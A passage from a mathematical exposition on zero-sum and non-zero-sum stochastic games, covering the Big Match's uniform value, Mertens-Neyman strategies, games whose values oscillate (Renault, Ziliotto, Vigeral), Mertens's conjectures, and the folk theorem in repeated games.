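The column player could also play N Rights followed by Lefts, the reply that defeats Markov strategies with a finite sum. But each Left lowers the count, so the row player is certain to play Top after at most N + 9 Lefts. Until then, the earlier Rights keep the row player's average from falling far below 1/2.

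For every T and every strategy of the column player, the row player's expected average satisfies

$$U_T\ge\frac{M}{2(M+1)}-\frac{M}{2T}.$$

| Guaranteed average | T = 100 | T = 1,000 | T = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| M = 9 | 0.405 | 0.4455 | 0.44955 |
| M = 99 | 0 | 0.4455 | 0.49005 |

A larger M gives a better eventual guarantee, but the game must run longer before the guarantee holds. The row player can bring the guarantee arbitrarily close to 1/2 by choosing M large enough, and the column player can hold the average to 1/2 by tossing a fair coin at each stage. The uniform value of the Big Match is therefore 1/2.

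### Why the guarantee holds

As long as the game continues, the row player has played only Bottom, so the column player's strategy amounts to a sequence of Lefts and Rights, perhaps chosen at random. It is enough to prove the bound for each fixed sequence.

Suppose the row player first plays Top at stage k. The count never falls below −M before then, so the column player chose Right in at least (k − 1 − M)/2 of the first k − 1 stages. The row player's total before stage k is therefore at most M/2 less than if each of those stages had paid 1/2. (If the row player never plays Top, the same argument works with k = T + 1.) Treating each stage before Top as paying 1/2 therefore overstates the average by at most M/(2T).

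It remains to show that the expected pretend payoff is at least M/(2(M + 1)) at every stage. Write $x=1/(M+1)^2$ for the probability of Top at the first stage. The first stage pays at least (1 − x)/2, which is large enough. For later stages, notice that after a Left the strategy continues as if it had started with M − 1, and after a Right as if it had started with M + 1. So if the bound holds at stage t for every M, the expected payoff at stage t + 1 is at least

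$$x+(1-x)\frac{M-1}{2M}=\frac{M}{2(M+1)}\quad\text{after a first Left},$$

$$(1-x)\frac{M+1}{2(M+2)}=\frac{M}{2(M+1)}\quad\text{after a first Right}.$$

For M = 0 the bound is zero, so there is nothing to prove. By induction, the bound holds at every stage.

The two lines give the same number because the probability of Top is an inverse square, so the column player gains nothing from either action. The bound is also tight in the long run. If M = 9 and the column player alternates Right, Left, Right, Left, then in each pair of stages the game ends at 0 with probability 1/100 and at 1 with probability (99/100)(1/121), so the row player's long-run average is exactly 0.45.

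### Every finite zero-sum game

Kohlberg extended the result in 1974 to all finite games with a single non-absorbing state. In 1981 Mertens and Neyman proved that every zero-sum game with finitely many states and actions has a uniform value if both players see the states and past actions. The uniform value equals the limit value.

Their strategy treats the game as if it were discounted, but keeps changing the discount rate. In Renault's presentation, payoffs lie between 0 and 1 and the row player keeps a counter d. At stage t it plays an optimal stationary strategy for the current rate $\lambda_t$. It then sees its payoff $g_t$ and the new state $s_{t+1}$, and updates the counter:

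$$d_{t+1}=\max\{d_1,\;d_t+g_t-v_{\lambda_t}(s_{t+1})+4\varepsilon\}.$$

The next rate is a decreasing function of the counter. A payoff above the value of the new state raises the counter and makes the player more patient. A low payoff makes the player less patient, but the rate never rises above the initial $\lambda_1$.

In the Big Match, if the rate is $\lambda=1/d^2$, the row player plays Top with probability λ/(1 + λ) = 1/(d² + 1). Each Right raises the counter and each Left lowers it, in both cases by about 1/2. This strategy is nearly the same as the one that uses the count m.

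The proof follows the quantity

$$Z_t=v_{\lambda_t}(s_t)-\varphi(\lambda_t),$$

where φ is a small correction that shrinks to 0 with λ. The aim is to show that $Z_t$ is a submartingale, a random sequence whose expected next value is never below its current value.

Because the row player uses an optimal strategy for $\lambda_t$,

$$E\big[\lambda_t g_t+(1-\lambda_t)v_{\lambda_t}(s_{t+1})\big]\ge v_{\lambda_t}(s_t),$$

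where the expectation is conditional on the history up to stage t. The expected value of the next state can therefore be lower than the value of the current state by at most $\lambda_t$ times the expected surplus, $g_t-v_{\lambda_t}(s_{t+1})$. A surplus also raises the counter, and the choice of φ ensures that a rise in the counter lowers φ by about $\lambda_t$ times as much. In $Z_t$, this makes up for the loss of value.

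The extra 4ε in the update adds about $4\varepsilon\lambda_t$ to the expected change in $Z_t$. Two errors of at most $\varepsilon\lambda_t$ each can offset up to half of this. The first comes from the approximation in φ and the second from the change in the discount rate. Bewley and Kohlberg's bound on the variation of $v_\lambda$ limits the second error. So $Z_t$ rises by at least $2\varepsilon\lambda_t$ in expectation at each stage.

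So the expected value of the current state never falls more than ε below its starting level. Since $Z_t$ cannot exceed 1, the expected rates $\lambda_t$ add up to at most 1/ε over the whole game. The rate therefore equals $\lambda_1$ at most $1/(\varepsilon\lambda_1)$ times on average, and these stages have little effect when T is large.

At the other stages, the payoff under the update rule equals the value of the new state, plus the change in the counter, minus 4ε. The counter never falls below its starting level, so its changes add up to at least 0. Once the small errors are included, the row player averages at least the limit value minus 8ε over every sufficiently long horizon, whatever the column player does. By symmetry, the column player has a strategy with the corresponding guarantee.

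Hansen and colleagues note that Mertens and Neyman's strategies also come close to the value when the payoff is the lower limit of the average along each play. Simpler, stationary strategies are enough if the players never move simultaneously, or if the game is irreducible, meaning that the same set of states keeps recurring whatever the players do.

The number of values the counter can take in Mertens and Neyman's strategy grows in proportion to the number of stages. Hansen and colleagues reduce this to logarithmic growth, so going from a thousand stages to a million only doubles the bound on memory. Each possible value of their counter is a fixed multiple of the next lower one. The counter changes only occasionally, at random, with probabilities that keep its expected change the same as in the original strategy. The guarantee holds even if the column player sees the counter. It is still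 unknown whether finite hidden memory and a clock are enough in every finite game, as they are in the Big Match.

### Imprecise time preferences

The guarantee also covers other weights $w_1\ge w_2\ge\cdots$ that add up to 1, since the weighted payoff, like the discounted one, is an average of the $U_T$, with weight $T(w_T-w_{T+1})$ on each. For the counting strategy in the Big Match, the bound becomes

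$$\frac{M}{2(M+1)}-\frac M2\,w_1.$$

With M = 9, the row player gets at least 0.405 whenever the first stage's weight $w_1$ is at most 0.01, including under discounting at λ = 0.01. Ziliotto notes that in any finite zero-sum game, one strategy is near-optimal for all such weights if $w_1$ is small enough.

*Robust Optimization in Stochastic Games* deals with a player that may be impatient and knows only roughly how much weight it gives each stage, such as a government whose members disagree about discounting. Neyman measures the distance between two sets of weights by their largest difference at any single stage. By this measure, the averages over 1,000 and over 1,000,000 stages are less than 0.001 apart, although 99.9% of the longer average's weight falls after stage 1,000, where the shorter one has none.

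Neyman proves that in every finite zero-sum game, for any ε > 0, there is a distance δ such that, for any set of weights all within δ of one another, a single strategy comes within ε of the value for all of them. The value also varies by at most ε across the set. The player can choose near-optimal strategies that change gradually as the weights change.

In the early stages, the player follows a good strategy for a short game with the given weights, in which the final payoff is the remaining weight times the uniform value of the state reached. The player then switches to a strategy like Mertens and Neyman's. A compactness argument shows that finitely many such strategies cover all possible weights. Neyman also shows that a game, even one with infinitely many states, has this robustness exactly when it has a uniform value.

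Exactly optimal play cannot always change gradually with the weights. Suppose a single player must choose either 1 now and 0 forever after, or 0 now and 1 forever after. The best choice switches abruptly when $w_1$, the weight on the first payoff, passes 1/2. But near that point both choices are worth about 1/2, so the player can change gradually from one to the other by randomising, losing little payoff.

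Neyman relates the need for memory to the principle of ignoring sunk costs. In the Big Match, past payoffs change neither the state nor the payoffs still available, so a player who knows the weights can forget past payoffs. But a player who must do well under many weights at once has to remember them, because high early payoffs already contribute much of what is needed for a good average at moderately long horizons, and the player can then do more to protect the average at longer ones.

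### Windows that start late

All of these weights favour early stages. The guarantee can fail if someone else chooses the stage at which averaging starts. Suppose the row player in the Big Match uses M = 9 and the column player plays 1,000 Rights and then 500 Lefts. The row player averages about 0.60 over all 1,500 stages. But the count is so high during the Lefts that the probability of ever playing Top in those 500 stages is below 0.001, so the average over them is also below 0.001.

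Ziliotto proved that no strategy of the row player secures a positive amount over every sufficiently long window, wherever it starts. Neyman (2026) gives a short argument for the same conclusion in *The Big Match under translation-invariant charges*. Suppose the column player draws an infinite sequence of moves in advance, choosing Left at each stage with a small probability p. Whenever the row player plays Top, the column player's move is Left with probability only p, so the game ends at 1 with probability at most p. Therefore, with probability at least 1/2, the column player draws a sequence against which the game ends at 1 with probability at most 2p. But almost every sequence contains runs of Lefts of every length, and during such a run the row player earns something only if the game has ended at 1. So some fixed sequence holds the row player's average to at most 2p over arbitrarily long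 windows.

These windows can come extremely late. With p = 0.01, the first run of 100 Lefts takes about $10^{200}$ stages on average.

If both players know the window, the value is still 1/2, so the failure concerns only the strategy. Ziliotto shows that in every finite zero-sum game, the values over long windows converge to the limit value, however late the windows start. In a one-player problem, a single strategy is enough. Ziliotto cites Renault and Venel's result that one strategy is near-optimal for all weights whose stage-to-stage changes add up to a small enough amount, which includes all long windows.

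With two players, even the values under such weights can converge to something other than the limit value. Ziliotto constructs a game with a good state that pays 1, a bad state that pays 0, and two absorbing states. The row player can keep the current state for another stage by accepting a payoff of 0. Starting from the good state, the limit value is 1/2. Suppose only n³ blocks of n stages each have weight, separated by gaps of n⁵ stages with no weight. The changes in the weights add up to about 2/n, yet the value tends to 1 as n grows.

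If play is in the bad state, the row player can use the gap between blocks to return to the good one, with almost no risk that the game ends at 0 forever. It can then keep play in the good state without loss until the next block. Within a block, the column player must take a risk of about 1/n² that the game ends at 1 forever in order to drive play out of the good state. It can do this in only a small share of the n³ blocks before the accumulated risk becomes too high.

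Neyman's paper on the Big Match also covers weightings that give each stage weight zero and do not change when the whole stream shifts by one stage. Like the Banach limits described earlier, they assign a number to every bounded stream, but that number can differ from the long-run average. Such a weighting can depend entirely on windows of stages that grow longer but are spaced so far apart that they make up a vanishing share of all stages.

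Suppose a weighting puts a share α on ordinary long-run averages and the rest on windows of this kind. The column player can still hold the payoff to 1/2 and no lower. For a suitable choice of windows, fixed before play, Neyman shows that the most the row player can guarantee is

$$\frac{\alpha}{1+\alpha}.$$

This is 1/2 for α = 1, 1/3 for α = 1/2 and 0 for α = 0, so the game has no value for any α below 1.

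To derive the formula, let the column player again use a sequence with a share p of Lefts, this time with only Lefts in almost all of the special windows. Let A be the probability that the game ends at 1, and S the probability that the row player never plays Top. The row player's payoff is then A + Sα(1 − p). For p = α/(1 + α), α(1 − p) equals p, so the payoff is A + pS. If the column player draws its Lefts at random, A averages p times the probability that the row player ever plays Top. The payoff therefore averages p, so the column player can choose a sequence for which it is at most p. The hard part of the proof is to find windows that work against every strategy of the row player.

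In a finite one-player problem, Blackwell's stationary strategy is optimal under all of these weightings, because its total payoff over any N consecutive stages stays within a fixed distance of N times the limit value, and no other strategy can exceed N times the limit value by more than a constant. The same holds for zero-sum games in which both players have stationary strategies that are optimal for the long-run average, but in the Big Match only the column player has such a strategy.

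## Games whose optimal averages oscillate for ever

The values of a zero-sum game converge as the horizon grows if the game has finitely many states and actions and both players see the state. If the players have infinitely many actions, or cannot see the state, the values may oscillate for ever, even though both players play optimally at every horizon. In the best-known examples, each player must repeatedly escape a bad state, and one player can time the escape more precisely than the other.

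### Escaping at the right rate

Renault's tutorial describes a game with four states. Player 1 receives a payoff of 1 per stage in the good state and 0 in the bad state. The other two states are absorbing, one with a payoff of 1 at every stage and the other with a payoff of 0. Player 2 wants player 1's payoff to be low, so it wants to leave the good state as much as player 1 wants to leave the bad one.

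In the bad state, only player 1 acts, choosing a rate α. Play then moves to the good state with probability α, gets stuck at a payoff of 0 with probability α², and otherwise stays in the bad state. In the good state, player 2 chooses a rate β in the same way. Play then moves to the bad state with probability β, gets stuck at a payoff of 1 with probability β², and otherwise stays in the good state.

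A player who chooses rate α needs about 1/α stages to escape and has a chance of about α of getting stuck first. Player 2 may choose any rate from 0 to 1/2, but player 1 may choose only 1/4, 1/16, 1/64 and so on.

If both players keep small positive rates fixed, play eventually gets stuck, and the probability that it gets stuck at 1 is close to β/(α + β). The long-run average payoff therefore exists for every such pair of rates, but the best rates depend on how patient the players are.

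To find them, read λ as the probability that the game stops after each stage. The discounted payoff is then the expected payoff at the last stage. We can also treat the game as over once play gets stuck, since the payoff no longer changes. A visit to the bad state lasts about 1/α stages, so it ends the game, with payoff 0, with probability

$$e_1\approx\frac{\lambda}{\alpha}+\alpha .$$

A visit to the good state ends the game, with payoff 1, with probability $e_2\approx\lambda/\beta+\beta$. The visits alternate, so when both probabilities are small the discounted payoff is about

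$$\frac{e_2}{e_1+e_2}.$$

Whatever the opponent does, each player should therefore make its own ending probability as small as possible. A rate of c√λ gives an ending probability of (c + 1/c)√λ, so the ideal rate is √λ, which gives 2√λ.

Player 2 can always choose √λ. If player 1's best available rate is c√λ, the value is close to

$$\frac{2}{2+c+1/c}.$$

When √λ is a power of 1/4, player 1 can also choose the ideal rate, and the value is close to 1/2. When √λ is midway between two consecutive powers of 1/4 on a logarithmic scale, every available rate is at least twice or at most half the ideal. Then c + 1/c is at least 5/2, so the limit is at most 2/(9/2) = 4/9. Player 1 reaches this bound with either of the two nearest rates.

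The good case for player 1 occurs at $\lambda=2^{-4n}$ and the bad case at $\lambda=2^{-4n-2}$. Both sequences go to 0, so $v_\lambda$ has no limit. (The sequences printed at the end of Renault's proof, $2^{-2n}$ and $2^{-2n-1}$, do not meet the conditions that the proof sets for them.)

Renault derives these limits from Shapley's equations, which also give the exact values:

| λ | Ideal rate √λ | Player 1's best rate | Value from the bad state | Value from the good state |
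|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/256 | 1/16 | 1/16 | 0.471 | 0.529 |
| 1/1,024 | 1/32 | 1/16 | 0.430 | 0.463 |
| 1/4,096 | 1/64 | 1/64 | 0.492 | 0.508 |
| 1/16,384 | 1/128 | 1/64 | 0.441 | 0.449 |
| 1/65,536 | 1/256 | 1/256 | 0.498 | 0.502 |

Player 1 cannot make up for the missing rates by randomising. At λ = 1/1,024, it could average a rate of 1/32 by using 1/16 a third of the time and 1/64 otherwise. But the risk depends on the average of the squared rates, which is 1.5 times the square of 1/32. The ending probability is about 2.5√λ, the same as with either rate alone.

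The difference between 2√λ and 2.5√λ vanishes as λ goes to 0, but it still affects the limit because the number of visits grows like 1/√λ. At λ = 1/16,384, for example, a visit ends the game with probability about 1/64 in the good state and 1/51 in the bad one. The game therefore lasts about 57 visits on average, and player 1's small disadvantage applies at every other visit.

The T-stage values cannot converge either. If they did, they would converge uniformly over starting states, because there are only four, and by Ziliotto's Tauberian theorem $v_\lambda$ would converge too.

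### A state that neither player can see

In Renault's game, the rules forbid some of player 1's rates. Ziliotto (2016), in *Zero-Sum Repeated Games*, obtained the same effect with finitely many actions by hiding the state. His game has seven states and gives each player two actions, continue and quit. The players see all past actions and payoffs, as well as a public signal, D or D′, after each stage, so they always hold the same belief about the state. They know whether the current state's payoff is 1 or 0, but several states have the same payoff, so the payoff alone does not identify the state.

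Player 1 controls two states that pay 0, one safe and one dangerous. Quitting in the safe state moves play to the states that pay 1, and quitting in the dangerous state makes the payoff 0 forever. Play always enters this pair of states through the dangerous one. When player 1 continues, the players see D or D′ with probability 1/2 each. The probability that the state is dangerous halves after D and becomes 1 after D′.

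After n signals D in a row, quitting therefore carries a risk of $2^{-n}$. A run of n such signals takes $2^{n+1}-2$ stages on average, like n heads in a row with a fair coin, so halving the risk roughly doubles the expected wait, as in the four-state game.

Player 2 controls the non-absorbing states with payoff 1, and faces the same choice with the payoffs reversed. Because of an extra hidden state, player 2's risk falls only at every second consecutive D, each time by a factor of four. Player 1 can reach the risks 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, while player 2 can reach only 1/4, 1/16, 1/64 and so on. Player 2 never benefits from quitting after an odd number of Ds, because the last D adds a delay without reducing the risk.

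With risk r, a visit ends the game with probability about 2λ/r + r. This probability is smallest at r = √(2λ). Along $\lambda=2^{-4m-1}$, the ideal risk is $2^{-2m}$, which both players can choose, and $v_\lambda$ tends to 1/2. Along $\lambda=2^{-4m-3}$, the ideal risk is $2^{-2m-1}$, which only player 1 can choose. Player 2 must use twice or half that risk, and $v_\lambda$ tends to 2.5/(2 + 2.5) = 5/9.

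When λ = 1/32,768, which belongs to the second sequence, player 1 quits after seven Ds in a row, with an average wait of 254 stages and a risk of 1/128. Player 2 can quit after six Ds, with an average wait of 126 stages and a risk of 1/64, or after eight, with an average wait of 510 stages and a risk of 1/256. Either choice ends the game with a probability of about 0.0195 per visit, compared with 0.0156 for player 1.

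Ziliotto adapts the example to other kinds of information. In one version the players see only each other's actions and produce the signals themselves by randomising between two actions. Whether their choices match works like a fair coin that neither player can bias alone. In another version, with five states, player 2 sees the state and player 1 does not. A third version resembles Renault's game, except that player 2 has the restricted rates, and its discounted values again approach both 1/2 and 5/9.

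### Making the T-stage values oscillate

In a T-stage game with s stages left, the players act roughly as if λ were 1/s, so the ideal risk rises as the end approaches. A single game may therefore include stretches that favour player 1 and stretches that do not. Ziliotto keeps these from averaging out by slowing the oscillation until almost all of a T-stage game falls within one stretch.

The construction adds hidden states so that player 1's risk falls only at every r-th D in a row, by a factor of $2^r$. Player 2's risk falls only at every 2r-th D, by a factor of $4^r$. The game then has 3r + 4 states, and r = 1 is the original game. The discounted value still approaches 1/2 along one sequence, and along another it approaches

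$$\frac{2^r+2^{-r}}{2^r+2^{-r}+2}.$$

This is 5/9 for r = 1, 0.68 for r = 2 and 0.94 for r = 5.

The proof compares $v_T$ with the discounted value at λ = 1/T, as in finite games. For any shorter horizon n, the gap between them is at most n/T plus the total change in $v_\lambda$ between λ = 1/T and λ = 1/n. The total change over all λ is infinite here, unlike in finite games, but near the selected discount rates $v_\lambda$ hardly changes while λ grows by a factor of about $2^{r/2}$. Ziliotto can therefore choose n much smaller than T and still keep the total change between 1/T and 1/n small.

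With r = 20, the game has 64 states, and Ziliotto's bounds imply that $v_T$ rises above 0.98 and falls below 0.51 infinitely often. One full cycle multiplies the horizon by $2^{80}$, or about $10^{24}$, so anyone who calculated $v_T$ only up to a million stages could easily conclude that it converges.

The later Tauberian theorem shows that slowing the oscillation was not strictly necessary. In games with a hidden state, a small change in the starting belief changes the values only slightly, so if $v_T$ converged from every belief, it would converge uniformly. By the theorem, $v_\lambda$ would then converge too. Since $v_\lambda$ does not converge in the seven-state game, $v_T$ must also fail to converge there from at least some starting beliefs.

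### Two conjectures of Mertens

In 1986, Mertens made two conjectures about all finite zero-sum games in which the players receive signals about the state and each other's actions. The first was that $v_T$ and $v_\lambda$ converge to the same limit. The second was that if player 1 observes everything player 2 observes, player 1 can guarantee that limit at every long horizon. Over the following decades, researchers proved both conjectures for many classes of games.

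Ziliotto's seven-state game refutes both conjectures. The first fails because $v_\lambda$ has no limit. The game meets the second conjecture's condition that player 1 observes everything player 2 observes, since the players share all their information, but there is no limit for player 1 to guarantee. The players also take turns and see their payoffs, so neither simultaneous moves nor hidden payoffs can explain the failure.

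### Transitions that oscillate

Vigeral gave the first example with compact action sets. A compact set of numbers is closed and bounded, such as the interval [0, 1]. Player 1's rates in Renault's game form a compact set once we add 0, which changes nothing because a player who never leaves the bad state earns 0. Vigeral's example disproved a conjecture that finitely many states, compact action sets, and continuous payoffs and transitions are enough for convergence.

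Vigeral starts from a finite game whose values do converge. It has two states, with payoffs 1 and −1, and in each of them both players choose to stay or quit. If exactly one player quits, play moves to the other state. If both quit, play gets stuck at the current payoff with probability $p_+$ in the state that pays 1, or $p_-$ in the state that pays −1, and otherwise stays. The limit value is

$$\frac{\sqrt{p_+}-\sqrt{p_-}}{\sqrt{p_+}+\sqrt{p_-}}.$$

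It is 0 if the two probabilities are equal, and 1/3 if $p_+=1$ and $p_-=1/4$. As the players become more patient, they quit less often, but $p_+$ and $p_-$ stay the same.

Vigeral replaces the probabilities of quitting with actions from the interval [0, 1/16] and lets the ratio of the two probabilities of getting stuck depend on those actions. More patient players choose smaller actions, so if the ratio keeps oscillating as the actions go to 0, the value keeps oscillating as the players become more patient. The transitions can still be continuous, because the probabilities of moving and of getting stuck both go to 0 with the actions.

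To find suitable transitions, Vigeral works backwards. He chooses the discounted values first and solves for transition probabilities that produce them. One choice makes the average of the values from the two non-absorbing states equal to

$$\frac{1}{16}\sin\big(\ln\ln(1/\lambda)\big),$$

with the two values a distance of 2√λ apart. This average changes so slowly that $v_T$ approaches the same range of numbers as $v_\lambda$, from −1/16 to 1/16. It peaks near λ = 0.008, and the next trough comes only at about $\lambda=10^{-48}$.

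Vigeral notes that in every game with finitely many states and compact action sets, the values converge from at least two starting states, and that they always converge if there is only one non-absorbing state. An example without a limit therefore needs at least four states, which is the number this one has.

Vigeral also argues that the values oscillate because the transitions oscillate infinitely often, not because the transitions lack smoothness. Relabelling the actions, for example by renaming the action x³ as x, makes the transitions as smooth as desired without changing the values. Vigeral left open whether the values must converge if each state has a single player in control. The four-state games of Ziliotto and Renault showed that they need not.

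### Actions that polynomials can describe

For finite games, convergence follows from describing the values with finitely many polynomial conditions. In *Definable zero-sum stochastic games* (2013), Bolte, Gaubert and Vigeral extend this approach to infinitely many actions. For example, a game has both a limit value and a uniform value if it has finitely many states, its transitions are polynomials in the players' actions, and finitely many polynomial inequalities describe the action sets.

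If the transitions are polynomials, a mixed strategy over infinitely many actions affects them only through finitely many averages, such as the average action and the average squared action. Otherwise, the infinitely many probabilities in such a strategy could still be a problem. In Renault's game, player 1's choice matters only through the averages of α and α².

The transitions in Renault's game are polynomials, but $v_\lambda$ oscillates because of the set of rates player 1 may choose. Finitely many polynomial inequalities can't describe this set, because they only describe sets of numbers made up of finitely many intervals and isolated points, and the powers of 1/4 are infinitely many isolated points. If player 1 could choose any rate from 0 to 1/2, both players would choose about √λ and $v_\lambda$ would tend to 1/2.

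*Communicating Zero-Sum Product Stochastic Games* (2017) gives another example, in which each player moves within their own set of 16 states. One player's actions again include 0 and the powers of 1/4, and the values do not converge. The paper calls it essential that polynomial inequalities cannot describe this set of actions, because the game would otherwise have a uniform value.

The theorem extends beyond polynomials to any family of sets and functions that rules out infinite oscillation in a suitable sense, provided that the transitions are sums of products in which each factor depends on only one player's action. Polynomial transitions have this form.

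### A single player with a hidden state

Hiding the state does not prevent convergence if there is only one player. Renault states a general theorem that, in one-player problems, if $v_T$ converges uniformly over all starting states along one sequence of horizons, then no other sequence can give a different limit.

To see why, suppose that $v_T$ is close to a function w at some long horizons and to w′ at others. From a starting state z, the player can average about w′(z) over a very long horizon. If we cut that play into blocks of a shorter length n for which $v_n$ is close to w, at least one block averages about w′(z) or more. Let z′ be the state in which that block starts. Then w(z′) is at least about w′(z).

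The player can first move from z to z′, which takes a negligible share of a long enough horizon. So w(z) is at least w(z′), and therefore at least w′(z). Exchanging w and w′ gives the opposite inequality, so they are equal. If transitions are random, the same argument works with expected values.

When the state is hidden, z is the player's belief. A small change in belief changes the values only slightly, so every sequence of horizons has a subsequence along which $v_T$ converges uniformly. Only one limit is possible, so $v_T$ itself converges. In Ziliotto's game, $v_T$ also converges uniformly along some sequences of horizons, but the limit depends on the sequence. The argument for a single limit fails there because the opponent also affects the state, so a player cannot simply move to z′.

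This limit is also the highest lower-limit average that the player can reach or approach. Novikov (2026), in *Strategies in POMDPs with Stage Duration*, uses this fact to study the effect of slowing the state down. At each stage, the state changes as usual with probability h and otherwise stays where it is. If the player's signal is a fixed function of the state, the player can get any lower-limit average from the slower problem in the original too, so slowing the state down never raises the limit. If the player sees the state, slowing it down doesn't affect the limit. With random signals, slowing the state down can raise the limit, because the player has time to work out the state before it changes.

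### Beliefs that forget the past

One way to ensure that the limit exists in two-player games with a hidden state is to require that the players' shared belief stop depending on its starting point. Chatterjee, Lurie and colleagues (2026) formalize this requirement in *Approximating the Uniform Value in Hidden Stochastic Games with Doeblin Condition*. For every ε > 0, there must be a number of stages m and a probability δ > 0 that work for every pair of strategies. Each pair must have a belief b such that, from every starting belief, the players' belief at stage m is within ε of b with probability at least δ.

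In a simple example with two hidden states, a signal appears with probability 1/2 at each stage and shows that the new state is the first one. Whatever the players believed before, their belief after one stage is the same with probability at least 1/2. In games without signals, it is enough that any long sequence of actions brings all starting beliefs close together. In games with signals, it is enough that every sequence of actions and signals of some fixed length gives a positive probability of moving from each state to every other.

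Chatterjee and colleagues prove that every game satisfying the condition has a uniform value that does not depend on the starting belief. The proof approximates the game by a finite one in which the players see the state. Each state of the finite game records a rounded belief and a limited amount of recent history.

The proof then compares the two games in long blocks. At the start of each block, the players' beliefs in the two games may differ, but repeated chances to reset bring them close with high probability. For the rest of the block, which is much longer, the players can act the same way in both games and receive nearly the same payoffs. The average payoffs are therefore close at every horizon. The finite game has a uniform value by Mertens and Neyman's theorem, and as the rounding becomes finer, this value converges to the uniform value of the original game.

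If m and δ are computable for each ε, the same approximation gives an algorithm that finds the uniform value to any required accuracy. But no algorithm can compute this value exactly for every game that satisfies the condition.

Chatterjee and colleagues show that games with a weaker form of forgetting may still lack a uniform value. Ziliotto's game has this weaker property. If the same history of actions and signals is possible from two starting beliefs, the resulting beliefs are nearly the same after enough stages. A signal D′ or a decision to quit makes them equal at once, and a long run of Ds brings them together gradually.

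Ziliotto's game fails the stronger condition because play stuck at 1 and play stuck at 0 never lead to the same belief. Any game with two absorbing states fails it for the same reason, but many such games have a uniform value when the players see the state. The condition is therefore sufficient for convergence but far from necessary.

### Games that cannot go back

Absorbing states can also help ensure that the limit exists, if play cannot keep returning to the same situation. *Acyclic Gambling Games* (2017) notes that several classes of games with known limit values are irreversible in this sense. In absorbing games, play leaves the only non-absorbing state at most once. In splitting games, the expected next value of the state equals its current value, as when an informed player controls beliefs, so the state eventually settles down. In Ziliotto's and Renault's examples, by contrast, play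 alternates between good and bad states about 1/√λ times before the game effectively ends.

Irreversibility can restore the limit even when both players have private information. *Mertens conjectures in absorbing games with incomplete information* (Ziliotto, 2021) proves both of Mertens's conjectures for games in which each player receives a private signal about the state at the start and the state can change at most once. The proof uses a new way to approximate how beliefs change, which Ziliotto expects to work for other classes of games.

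Whether the values converge can also depend on who controls the state. Castellon Koltun and colleagues cite a proof by Gensbittel, Oliu-Barton and Venel that they converge when the better-informed player controls the state. The values oscillate in Ziliotto's five-state example, where player 2 is fully informed and player 1 knows nothing about the state, but both players affect how it changes. For many other classes of games with signals, it is still unknown whether Mertens's conjectures hold.

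## Games with several interests: limits of equilibria and equilibria of the limit

In a zero-sum game, each horizon T has a single value, so one can ask whether the values converge as T grows. When the players' interests conflict only in part, the usual counterpart of optimal play is a Nash equilibrium, a strategy profile in which no player can raise its expected payoff by changing only its own strategy. A game can have many equilibria with different payoffs. The limit of the equilibrium payoffs as T grows can also differ from the equilibrium payoffs when players are paid the long-run average.

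### The prisoner's dilemma with a last stage

In the prisoner's dilemma used earlier, both players get −1 per stage if they cooperate and −2 if they defect. If the players know that the game lasts T stages, every Nash equilibrium gives each of them an average of −2, however large T is. Under the long-run average payoff, permanent cooperation is also an equilibrium outcome. The players can sustain it if each cooperates until the other defects and then defects forever, because a player who defects first gains 1 in that stage and then gets at most −2 per stage.

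The usual explanation of the finite game starts from the last stage. Both players defect there whatever happened before, so they have no reason to cooperate at the stage before, and so on. Sorin (1986), in *On Repeated Games with Complete Information*, points out that this argument covers only equilibria in which the players would also act rationally after histories that never occur. A Nash equilibrium need not meet this condition, because it can rest on a threat that would hurt the player who carried it out.

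The full proof starts from the last stage at which some player still cooperates with positive probability. After that stage, both players defect and each get −2 per stage. If the cooperating player instead defects from that stage on, it gains 1 at that stage and gets at least −2 at each later stage, whatever the opponent does. The original profile was therefore not an equilibrium.

This argument works because −2 is also each player's minmax payoff, the lowest payoff to which the opponent can hold it. Sorin proves the same result for every repeated game whose only one-shot equilibrium payoffs are the minmax payoffs. Having a dominant action is not enough, as one of Sorin's examples shows:

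| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 1, 0 | 2, 2 |
| Bottom | 0, 0 | 0, 1 |

Top and Right are each better whatever the other player does, so the only equilibrium of the one-shot game gives both players 2. But in the two-stage game, the players can start with Bottom and Left, for 0 each, and finish with Top and Right. If either player deviates at the first stage, the other plays Bottom or Left at the second. The deviator gets 1 at each stage, for a total of 2, the same as without deviating. An average of 1 each is therefore an equilibrium payoff. Here the minmax payoffs are 1, less than the one-shot equilibrium payoff of 2, so each player can still punish the other at the last stage.

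In the prisoner's dilemma repeated T times, cooperation is almost an equilibrium when T is large. If the opponent punishes defection, a player who defects only at the last stage raises their average payoff by only 1/T, but an exact equilibrium allows no gain from deviating.

Discounting gives another result because a discounted game has no last stage. By Sorin's formula, mutual defection is the only equilibrium outcome in this game when λ is above 1/2. When λ is at most 1/2, two players who punish defection can sustain cooperation. So the T-stage and discounted equilibria can have different limits, unlike the T-stage and discounted values of a finite zero-sum game.

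### The folk theorem

By the folk theorem, the equilibrium payoffs of a single-state game under the long-run average are exactly the payoff vectors that are both feasible and individually rational. A vector is feasible if it is a weighted average of the vectors in the payoff table, and individually rational if it gives every player at least their minmax payoff.

No equilibrium gives a player less than its minmax payoff, because the player could reply to the others' strategies at each stage and get at least that much. To reach any feasible payoff vector that meets this bound, the players agree on a sequence of actions whose long-run frequencies produce it. If one of them deviates, the others hold it to its minmax payoff forever. Whatever the deviator gains before the punishment has no effect on its long-run average.

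In the prisoner's dilemma, the equilibrium payoffs fill a quadrilateral with corners (−2, −2), (−2, −1/2), (−1, −1) and (−1/2, −2). For example, the players can repeat a three-stage cycle in which both cooperate twice and then only the row player defects. The row player averages −2/3 and the column player −5/3. The column player could gain 1 by defecting at the third stage, but would then average −2.

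*Hidden Stochastic Games and Limit Equilibrium Payoffs* (2014) notes that the folk theorem requires no assumptions on the payoffs. With two players, the discounted equilibrium payoffs also converge to the theorem's whole set as λ goes to 0. Sorin originally stated this for any number of players, but restricted it to two in a note added in proof because Forges, Mertens and Neyman had found a three-player counterexample. For two-player T-stage games, Sorin cites Benoit and Krishna's result that the equilibrium payoffs converge to the same set if the one-shot game has an equilibrium payoff other than the minmax payoffs.

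### A game where the two answers do not overlap

In the prisoner's dilemma, mutual defection is an equilibrium outcome at every horizon and under the long-run average. Sorin (1986), in *Asymptotic Properties of a Non-Zero Sum Stochastic Game*, gives a game in which no payoff vector appears in both sets:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 1, 0 forever | 0, 2 forever |
| Bottom | 0, 1, and play continues | 1, 0, and play continues |

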